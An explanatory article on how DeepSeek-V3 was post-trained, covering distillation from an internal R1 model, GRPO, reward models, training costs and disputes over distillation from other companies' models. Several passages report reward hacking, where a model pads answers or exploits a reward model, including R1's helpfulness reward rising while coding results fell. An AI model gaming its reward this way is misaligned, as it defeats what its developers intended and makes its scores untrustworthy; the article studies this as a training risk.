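# How DeepSeek-V3 was post-trained: distilled reasoning, reinforcement learning and self-rewarding

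## DeepSeek-V3 and the stages of its training

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released it on December 26, 2024. The hedge fund High-Flyer had started DeepSeek the year before as a laboratory for general AI research and became its main investor. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that a user needs to run the model, had gone online a day before the release. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that they came with no announcement or documentation.

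V3 has 671 billion weights, or parameters, and uses 37 billion of them to process each token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the release notice *Introducing DeepSeek-V3* (DeepSeek, 2024). In DeepSeek's own tests, the finished model beat the other open models of the day and came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. V3 scored 90.2 against Claude's 78.3 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but 42.0 against Claude's 50.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. DeepSeek has since moved on to newer models, and Muller (2026), in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, reported the arrival of V4 in April 2026.

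The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) mostly covers the model's design and the engineering of its large initial training run. A few pages near the end describe post-training, which turned the text predictor into an assistant.

### Base models and what comes after them

A base model has learned only to continue a text. Given "How do I boil an egg?", it may continue with another question about eggs, because on many web pages one question follows another. DeepSeek calls its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. When the technical report came out, Willison (2024) remarked in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that the report hardly documented the 14.8 trillion training tokens beyond calling them "high-quality and diverse".

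*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's later paper on its reasoning model, reports that the base model's training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately add anything written by other models. Some of the web pages, however, contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model had probably seen a fair amount of assistant-like writing before DeepSeek began training it as an assistant.

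Post-training covers all the training that follows the base model. It usually has two parts. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce chosen example answers, much as a new clerk might learn to answer customers' letters by copying out a folder of good replies. The quality and range of the examples limit how well this works. If the sample letters contain errors, the clerk will learn those errors, and if they cover only complaints about late parcels, the clerk will be poorly prepared for other letters.

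The second part, reinforcement learning (RL), requires a way to score answers but no sample answers. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In RL, developers can score arithmetic answers with a fixed check against an answer key, which is called a rule-based reward. Tasks like writing a poem have no answer key, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on graded examples and use it to do the scoring. The reward model may learn to favor long responses, in which case the model being trained will learn to pad its own. Earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward, instead of doing what the developers wanted, is called reward hacking.

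A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model, so that it learns some of that model's method without having to discover it.

### The order of the stages

DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. Two short further training runs then raised the length of text the model can handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000, and then to 128,000. Post-training started from the resulting model.

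For supervised fine-tuning DeepSeek assembled 1.5 million examples and went through the whole set twice. They came from two sources:

- **Reasoning examples** covered mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles. They go back to an unreleased DeepSeek-R1 model that wrote long chains of thought, and DeepSeek put its output through intermediate models and a filter to get shorter, cleaner answers.
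- **Other examples** covered creative writing, role-play and simple questions. An older chat model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote these answers, and human annotators checked them.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* does not give the share of V3's fine-tuning data that was distilled reasoning.

DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning on prompts from coding, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering. Its algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Fixed rules determined the rewards for answers that could be checked, such as a mathematics result in a set format or a program that could run against test cases. A reward model, which DeepSeek trained from the fine-tuned V3, scored free-form answers. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also used V3's own votes on answers as rewards. DeepSeek released the resulting chat model as DeepSeek-V3.

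A table in *DeepSeek-R1* sets the base model beside the chat model and gives a rough idea of what post-training changed.

| Test | What it measures | V3-Base | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | Obeying instructions about format | 58.6 | 86.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions across subjects | 64.4 | 75.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions across subjects | 87.1 | 88.5 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 20.1 | 24.9 |
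| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 90.1 | 86.5 |

The biggest gain is in following instructions, as one would expect from 1.5 million examples of instructions and good replies. General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, barely changes, and the Chinese exam score falls. On the multiple-choice exams, DeepSeek tested the base model by checking which option it rated most probable, usually after showing it a few solved questions, while the chat model had to write an answer, so part of each gap may come from the change of method.

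### What the training cost

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates the cost of training from the total hours of Nvidia H800 chip use, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (the base model) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

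The total number of GPU hours drew attention because it was so low. Willison pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained on a similar amount of text, had taken 30.84 million, about 11 times as many. The post-training figure is stranger than the total. Post-training took 5,000 GPU hours, which is less than 0.2% of the total, or about two and a half hours on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could probably both fit into 5,000 GPU hours, if the figure covers only the final runs. Pre-training used 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, 5,000 hours would be enough to train on about 28 billion tokens. The model went through three million examples in fine-tuning, counting repeats, which allows some 9,000 tokens per example. Most chat answers are much shorter, so fine-tuning would leave time to spare. Reinforcement learning is harder to estimate,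 since the model also has to generate the answers it learns from.

DeepSeek states that the total covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, trial runs that change or remove one component to see what it contributes. The total also leaves out salaries, because it is calculated as hours multiplied by the rental rate. The table has no entry for training the unreleased R1 model used to produce V3's reasoning examples. DeepSeek also doesn't say whether the 5,000 hours include training the intermediate models or generating the 1.5 million examples.

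The R1 model that DeepSeek published later gives some idea of the scale. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a cost of 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000, including a forerunner called DeepSeek-R1-Zero that supplied some of its early training data. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 of those hours, as many as the table lists for all of V3's post-training. The $10,000 in the table covers only the last step of the work behind V3's post-training. If the unreleased R1 cost a similar amount, the full cost was about 30 times as high, though still small next to pre-training, at about 5 percent of the total.

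### Two models called R1

The name "DeepSeek-V3" can refer to either a base model or the post-trained model made from it. R1 was built on the base model, and the post-trained model learned from R1, so DeepSeek's account is not circular.

DeepSeek used its internal R1 model to generate reasoning data for V3, so R1 must have been working before V3 was fine-tuned, and therefore before V3's release on December 26, 2024. DeepSeek had already opened a preview of a model in the R1 family to users of its chat site on November 20, as announced in *DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview is Now Live* (DeepSeek, 2024). Neither that notice nor V3's technical report indicates whether the preview and the internal R1 were the same model.

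By R1, most people mean the released model, which DeepSeek published as DeepSeek-R1 on January 20, 2025, twenty-five days after V3. Like the finished V3 chat model, it starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek trained it in four stages, alternating between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Vector Institute's *DeepSeek-R1* lists these stages in order.

DeepSeek also reused some of V3's fine-tuning data to train the released R1. The model's main fine-tuning set had about 800,000 examples, roughly 200,000 of which did not involve reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek reused V3 data only in this non-reasoning portion, so the released R1 was not trained directly on V3's distilled reasoning examples. Those examples could still influence it indirectly, because DeepSeek had the finished V3, which had trained on them, rewrite some of the released R1's training answers and grade others.

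No DeepSeek source on either model identifies the base model from which the internal R1 was trained. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the internal R1 only as "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". The November 2024 notice names no base model for the preview, and the later R1 paper does not discuss the subject.

The evidence about which model the internal R1 started from is mixed. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that R1-Lite-Preview used a smaller base than DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters. That would rule out V3-Base for the preview, but not necessarily for the internal R1. The R1 paper describes DeepSeek's early attempts to teach reasoning by reinforcement learning alone. Models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made no useful progress on the AIME, an American competition for high-school students, but models of 32, 230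 and 671 billion did. The largest of these was V3-Base. Any of the three could have been the starting point for the internal R1, but the paper doesn't link it to any of them.

The nature of the distillation depends on which base model the internal R1 was built on. If it was V3-Base, then V3 learned its reasoning from a model of the same size with the same pre-training, and DeepSeek was in effect moving skills from one version of a model to another. If the base was smaller, V3 learned from a smaller model. DeepSeek did the reverse a month later, when it used data from the released R1 to train models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

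## Fine-tuning on reasoning distilled from an internal R1

DeepSeek's internal R1 solved hard problems well, but its answers were poor examples for a chat model to copy. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists their faults as overthinking, poor formatting and excessive length. DeepSeek wanted V3 to have R1's accuracy but write ordinary worked solutions, so the intermediate models between R1 and V3 had to learn a style between R1's and that of an ordinary solution.

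### One problem's path into the training data

DeepSeek built one of these intermediate models, which it calls expert models, for each domain, such as mathematics, code or general reasoning. Suppose the mathematics expert's training set includes the problem "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 but not by 4?"

The problem goes into the set twice. One version pairs it with its original response, which might be two lines long: 33 of the numbers are divisible by 3, and 8 of those are also divisible by 4, which leaves 25. The other version pairs it with R1's response, in which R1 might reach 25, go back to list the multiples of 12, and then solve the whole problem again using another method. Only the R1 version includes a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's question. Here, the instructions call for reflection and verification.

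After fine-tuning on both versions, the expert model answers in the style of R1 when given the system prompt and in the style of a textbook otherwise.

Reinforcement learning then blends the styles. The expert answers at high temperature, which makes improbable words more likely, so its answers to the same problem vary a good deal. Some check a step even though no system prompt asks for it. If the check catches a mistake in counting the multiples of 12, that answer scores better, and training makes similar answers more likely. DeepSeek reports that the expert had absorbed R1's patterns after hundreds of RL steps, but does not say how it scored the experts' answers. For mathematics it presumably compared them with a known result, and such a reward does not by itself keep answers short.

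The last step is rejection sampling. The trained expert writes several answers to a problem, and DeepSeek keeps only those that pass a check. A kept answer to the divisibility problem, maybe five lines with one quick verification, becomes a training example for V3. DeepSeek does not give its criteria, but if it rejected long answers as well as wrong ones, much of the brevity came from this step. It also does not say how many answers it kept, who or what wrote the "original" responses, or which model the experts started from.

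### The other examples and the fine-tuning run

DeepSeek-V2.5 generated the examples that did not involve reasoning, and human annotators verified their "accuracy and correctness". It is unclear what those words mean for a poem, and DeepSeek does not describe the annotators' instructions.

V2.5 also wrote weaker responses than V3, the model trained on them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares models' answers to fairly simple requests, V2.5 scored 50.5 and the finished V3 scored 70.0. That lead probably came from V3's stronger base model and the later reinforcement learning, since V3 can't have gained it by imitating V2.5.

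DeepSeek fine-tuned the model for two epochs, or passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights, fell along a cosine curve from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁶. DeepSeek packed several examples into each training sequence, which saves computation when examples differ in length. It masked these examples from one another so that the model wouldn't, for instance, see the divisibility problem while learning to answer a request for a sonnet, and learn a connection that isn't there.

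### How much the distillation helped

DeepSeek tested the distilled data by training two copies of V2.5, one on short chains of thought and the other on data from the expert models. It then compared them on MATH-500 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. Lengths are averages in tokens.

| Training data for V2.5 | LiveCodeBench score | Answer length | MATH-500 score | Answer length |
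|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chains of thought | 31.1 | 718 | 74.6 | 769 |
| Data from the experts | 37.4 | 783 | 83.2 | 1,510 |

On MATH-500, the distilled model solved 43 more of the 500 problems than the baseline, cutting errors by a third, but its answers were nearly twice as long. It also improved at programming, where its answers were only 9 percent longer. DeepSeek says it chose V3's distillation settings to balance accuracy against length, but does not disclose them.

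The experiment used V2.5, which has about a third as many parameters as V3. DeepSeek reports no results for a V3 trained without the distilled data, so the effect on V3 has to be estimated indirectly. The finished V3 scored 90.2 on MATH-500 and 40.5 on LiveCodeBench. Distillation alone closed more than half of the gap between V2.5's baseline and V3's score on MATH-500, and two thirds of the gap on LiveCodeBench. It probably helped V3 considerably too, though a stronger base model makes fewer mistakes and so has less to gain.

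How much of the gain came from R1 is less clear. Unlike the baseline's data, the experts' data drew on R1, but the experts had also gone through their own reinforcement learning and wrote longer answers. An expert trained by reinforcement learning on the original responses alone might have produced part of the same gain, but DeepSeek does not report that comparison. Both benchmarks also consist of problems with checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't measure effects on writing, factual accuracy or safety.

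V3's own results were strong for 2024, especially on contest problems. The table gives scores from DeepSeek's tests. AIME scores are averaged over 16 attempts, and the Codeforces column shows the percentage of the programming site's human competitors that the model would outperform.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 23.3 | 31.1 | 24.8 |
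| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23.3 | 28.4 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.7 | 29.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 16.0 | 36.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 9.3 | 33.4 | 23.6 |

DeepSeek left models built for long reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1, out of this comparison. Its own reasoning models soon scored much higher than V3's 39.2. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reinforcement learning raised V3-Base from 15.6 to 77.9 on the same AIME problems, producing DeepSeek-R1-Zero. That model could write far longer answers than the 8,192 tokens DeepSeek allowed V3 in its tests.

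V3's lead did not extend to software repair, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better. This is consistent with the distilled data, whose programming examples came from contests. But distillation may not have caused the pattern, because V3-Base was already unusually good at mathematics and code.

### The dispute over outside teachers

DeepSeek names only its own models as teachers for V3's fine-tuning. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of also training on their models' outputs.

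DeepSeek has said that OpenAI-generated answers reached V3-Base by accident, through crawled web pages. This statement covers only the initial training, not the data used to build the internal R1 or the source of the original responses given to the experts. Text from an outside model could have entered V3's post-training at either point.

OpenAI made its first public accusation in January 2025, about a month after V3's release. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model*, the company said it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models", but it did not name a DeepSeek model. Bass and Ghaffary (2025) reported on a parallel inquiry at Microsoft in *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data*. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, later wrote that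 both companies had claimed R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT, in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

OpenAI went further in a February 12, 2026 memo to a US House committee, accusing DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to extract results from US models and train the next generation of R1 (Taipei Times, 2026). According to FDD's summary, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions through third-party routers and unauthorized resellers. The accusation concerns R1's successors, so it doesn't establish how DeepSeek trained V3.

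Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave a more detailed account, which attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an already completed answer, which would yield chain-of-thought training data. Others asked it to grade answers against a rubric, as a reward model would, or to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic based the attribution on shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata, which it says led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot inspect the underlying records.

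These tasks closely resemble parts of V3's post-training, and 150,000 exchanges would equal a tenth of its fine-tuning set. But Anthropic does not date the exchanges or name the DeepSeek model involved, so they can't be tied to V3. DeepSeek and the two other accused companies had not replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the largest figure, attributing over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek during 14 days of July 2026. That was a year and a half after V3's release, so the figure has no bearing on V3. Anthropic says that DeepSeek was after the reasoning of Anthropic's Opus models, and that it secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and collected the replies for training.

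By then the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to Moon (2026) in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. Its spokesperson, quoted by Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, defended distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate but objects to fraudulent accounts and use without permission, which the ministry's argument does not address.

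In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that new defenses reduced harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. Later that month, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reported allegations that the two Chinese companies had trained newer models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

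DeepSeek may have deliberately distilled from an outside model while post-training V3, but nobody has published evidence showing that it did. The later accusations make it easier to believe that DeepSeek would do this, but they are weak evidence about what it did in 2024.

### What else a student can learn from its teacher

Any teacher model's answers may pass on traits as well as skill. Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a teacher whose system prompt tells it to love cats. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, the student trains on those sequences, and the student may then show the same fondness.

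*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) extends the experiment to three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Ministral-8B. The traits are preferences for particular animals, actors and politicians, and the training text consists of number sequences or chess continuations. A filter removes any text that refers to the trait, openly or subtly. One student trains on text from a model prompted to have the trait, and a control student trains on text from the same model without that prompt. If only the first student ends up preferring owls, it must have picked up the preference from text in which a reader would see no reference to them.

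DeepSeek's rejection sampling would be a poor defense against this kind of transfer, because it filters out wrong answers and a teacher's quirks can appear just as easily in correct ones. V3's exposure depends partly on which models the internal R1 and the experts were trained from, which DeepSeek has not disclosed. Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, so a starting point other than V3-Base would lower the risk without removing it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits crossed between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects, as V3's fine-tuning set did. However, the love of owls was planted for an experiment, and these experiments do not show that V3 inherited anything undesirable.

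Safety training seems to have the opposite problem, since it can fail to pass from teacher to student. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models distilled from it. It found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training exchanges contained little on those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures for this and has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, but the result is easy to explain. A student trained on thousands of solved problems and no refusals learns to solve problems and gets no practice in refusing. Some of the teacher's caution might still pass subliminally, though less reliably when the two models have different origins, as Claude and DeepSeek's models do.

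DeepSeek's description of V3's fine-tuning data mentions no examples of refusing harmful requests. Its distillation experiment measured accuracy and response length, but not safety. DeepSeek's published measurements therefore don't show whether training on the experts' answers made V3 more willing to help with something dangerous.

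## Rewards, the GRPO algorithm and what DeepSeek-R1 took over

For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek needed a way to score V3's own answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes two "reward models", though one is only a set of fixed rules.

### Rules and a trained grader

For some mathematics problems, V3 had to put its final result in a box so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, a compiler ran V3's code against test cases. DeepSeek used rule-based checks like these wherever it could, because a wrong answer can't pass them by sounding persuasive.

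Rules check only the result, though, so a lucky guess of 25 on the divisibility problem earns the same reward as a careful count. Rules also limit which problems DeepSeek can use. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, because their correctness is hard to determine. Programming problems need good test cases, and the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder keep theirs private. For 7,655 problems from those sites, DeepSeek had V2.5 write programs that generated new tests. It then used known correct solutions to remove faulty tests, and kept those that known wrong solutions failed. DeepSeek doesn't say where V3's test cases came from.

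The trained reward model scores everything else. Some questions, such as why ice floats, have a reference answer that can be worded in many ways, and the reward model judges whether V3's answer matches it. A poem has no reference answer, so the reward model scores it from the request and the poem alone, which leaves more room for reward hacking.

To guard against reward hacking, DeepSeek trained the reward model on data that included the reasoning behind each score as well as the score. This could plausibly help, since having to justify a score may make it harder to reward padding. DeepSeek says that it "helps mitigate the risk of reward hacking in specific tasks", but doesn't name the tasks or give any measurement. One test would be to train a second reward model on scores alone and see which one V3 learned to exploit sooner.

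### How GRPO uses the rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) treats the model's answers to one question as a group. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are):

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and G is the number of answers. Suppose V3 tries the divisibility problem four times and answers 25, 33, 24 and 27. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely.

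If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software usually adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the rewards, so GRPO needs questions that the model gets right sometimes but not always.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If the reward model gave four poems 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, their advantages would again be 1.73 and three times −0.58. A difference that may be noise in the reward model's scores would then affect V3's training as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong sum.

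The advantages go into an objective, a quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

J = average over the group of [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ ]

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability the current model gives answer i, divided by the probability the model gave it when it wrote the answer. The ratio starts at 1, and the clip function limits it to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, for example, making a right answer more likely stops improving the training objective once the answer is 20 percent more likely than before, and making a wrong answer less likely stops improving it once the answer is 20 percent less likely. This keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much.

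The last term penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model that RL started from. Let xᵢ be the reference model's probability for the answer divided by the current model's. Then

Dᵢ = xᵢ − log xᵢ − 1

D is zero when the two models assign the answer the same probability and positive otherwise. If the current model finds an answer twice as likely as the reference model does, D is 0.19, and if it finds the answer half as likely, D is 0.31. The setting β controls how heavily D is weighted. DeepSeek gives no values of G, ε or β for V3.

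### Doing without a critic

GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that also clips its updates. PPO computes advantages using a critic, a second model that predicts from an unfinished answer how much reward the complete answer will earn. The critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes up a lot of memory. Accurate predictions are also difficult because the reward normally arrives only at the end, and a long chain of thought may reverse itself halfway. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the group's average reward, which requires generating several answers to every question.

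*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO in February 2024 and used it to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. The rewards came from a trained reward model, and GRPO was paired with fixed rules only later. According to V3's technical report, DeepSeek had also used GRPO for DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor.

DeepSeek later compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a model of 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when a setting called λ was at its usual value of 0.95, but nearly matched it when DeepSeek raised λ to 1. PPO relies least on the critic's predictions at that value, which fits DeepSeek's view that critics are hard to train for this work. GRPO's advantage in this single test, on one small model, was therefore mostly that it takes less compute and needs less tuning.

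### What critics found in the formula

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that two of GRPO's divisions distort what a model learns. One is the division by answer length. Shao and colleagues' version of the formula divides each answer's advantage by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 100 tokens with an advantage of −0.58 therefore gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token, while a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens with the same advantage gets 0.00058. This favours longer wrong answers over shorter ones.

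The other is the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If one answer in 16 is right, the standard deviation is 0.24, and if eight are right it is 0.5, so the division roughly doubles the weight of the lopsided question relative to the evenly split one. This might be useful for a hard problem that the model has just solved for the first time, but a problem it solves 15 times out of 16 gets the same boost.

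Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "done right". They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each version. With ordinary GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even after the rewards began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, without losing accuracy. They also found the division by length in popular PPO software, so the flaw isn't unique to GRPO. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports the same bias and finds that training on wrong answers contributes significantly to it.

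It is unclear how far this applies to V3. The formulas in the V3 and R1 reports treat each answer as a whole and do not divide by length, but neither report describes the code, which may have done so. Starting from a fine-tuned model may also have reduced the problem. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that averaging by length made training unstable for a small base model but not for one distilled from R1, whose answers to the same question varied less in length. V3's formula does divide by the standard deviation, so the criticism of that step applies.

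The drift penalty is also flawed. DeepSeek calls its estimate of the drift unbiased, meaning right on average. That is true for the size of the drift, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the updates computed from the estimate are biased. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps GRPO but describes a correction for this bias, along with a rule for ignoring some wrong answers that differ too much from what the current model would write. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics trained with GRPO but without the standard deviation or the drift penalty.

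### R1-Zero: rules and nothing else

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of the released R1, by applying GRPO to V3-Base without fine-tuning it first. Only rules determined the rewards, with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek suspected that human examples would limit the model, because people's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts.

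Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. This raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. Answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. It calls one passage, in which the model stops and reconsiders, an "aha moment".

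V3-Base showed some of this habit before RL. When Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 MATH questions, it wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking." They also found that R1-Zero's answers with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate, and suspected that some of the growth in answer length came from GRPO's bias. These findings don't undermine the gain on AIME, which measures correct answers, but they do suggest that RL mainly made the model far more reliable at using abilities it had picked up in pre-training. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found in 2024 that RL improved the answer their model gave most often, but not its chance of being right at least once in many tries.

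### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed Chinese and English in the same chain of thought, and it followed instructions badly. DeepSeek therefore started again from V3-Base and trained R1 as follows:

1. **Starter fine-tuning.** DeepSeek collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more readable style.
2. **First RL stage.** Rules supplied the rewards, with a bonus for keeping to one language.
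3. **Main fine-tuning.** About 600,000 reasoning examples came from the model that stage two produced, after rejection sampling. The other 200,000 were the non-reasoning examples partly taken from V3's data.
4. **Second RL stage.** Rules still scored the reasoning problems, and reward models scored general requests for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage, including on format instructions (IF-Eval) and open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0).

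| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After starter fine-tuning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After first RL stage | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After main fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After second RL stage (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME. The extra training stages improved its readability and its behavior toward users. Training on the starter set alone lowered its math score by 19 points, which later stages had to recover.

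R1's 25-point jump on AlpacaEval in the last stage deserves some suspicion. The helpfulness reward model had learned from V3's judgements of paired answers, so DeepSeek was training R1 to score well with one language model and then testing it with another, GPT-4 Turbo. But people liked R1 too. A few days after its release, it shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

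### When the reward model stopped helping

The second RL stage lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that longer use led to reward hacking. In the run it shows, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces problems got worse.

This is the best evidence available on the risk that V3's reward model posed, but it doesn't apply directly to V3. DeepSeek trained V3's reward model on written reasons, but doesn't mention doing so for R1's, which gave only a number. V3's reward model may have been harder to fool, or its training may have been too short for the problem to show. DeepSeek doesn't say how many steps V3's training ran, and it reports neither a limit on preference rewards nor a graph of reward against performance for V3.

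DeepSeek used only a weak drift penalty in R1's first RL stage. It set β to 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. It kept most of these settings for the second stage. A drift penalty can help prevent this kind of hacking by keeping a model close to answers like those its reward model was trained on, but with these settings it only slows the drift and puts no firm limit on how far the model can go.

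### V3 and R1 side by side

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Released R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | V3-Base | V3-Base |
| Fine-tuning examples | 1.5 million | A few thousand, then 800,000 |
| Source of reasoning examples | Experts trained on internal R1's answers | R1-Zero, then R1's own first RL stage |
| RL algorithm | GRPO | GRPO |
| Preference rewards | Duration not disclosed | Last 400 steps |
| H800 GPU hours | 5,000 | 147,000, including R1-Zero |
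| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| IF-Eval | 86.1 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of the 147,000 GPU hours used for R1. The GPU-hour figure for V3 excludes the hours spent on the internal R1 model that served as its teacher. R1 improved far less in software repair than in mathematics. DeepSeek says this is because it had done little RL on software tasks, which take a long time to evaluate.

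### Did V3 foreshadow R1?

The released R1 used the same base model and algorithm as V3 and much the same reward rules. A careful reader of V3's technical report in December 2024 could already have learned that DeepSeek had a model called R1, that it wrote long and accurate chains of thought, and that DeepSeek was using GRPO with automatic checks on mathematics and code. The report ends with plans that include improving models by "expanding their reasoning length and depth".

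DeepSeek was already using an internal R1 when it fine-tuned V3, though "foreshadowed" suggests that V3 came first and R1 grew out of it. The V3 report therefore partly disclosed a method already in use. It left out the most surprising part, that RL could produce strong reasoning from a base model without any examples to copy, and it doesn't specify whether DeepSeek had made the internal R1 that way.

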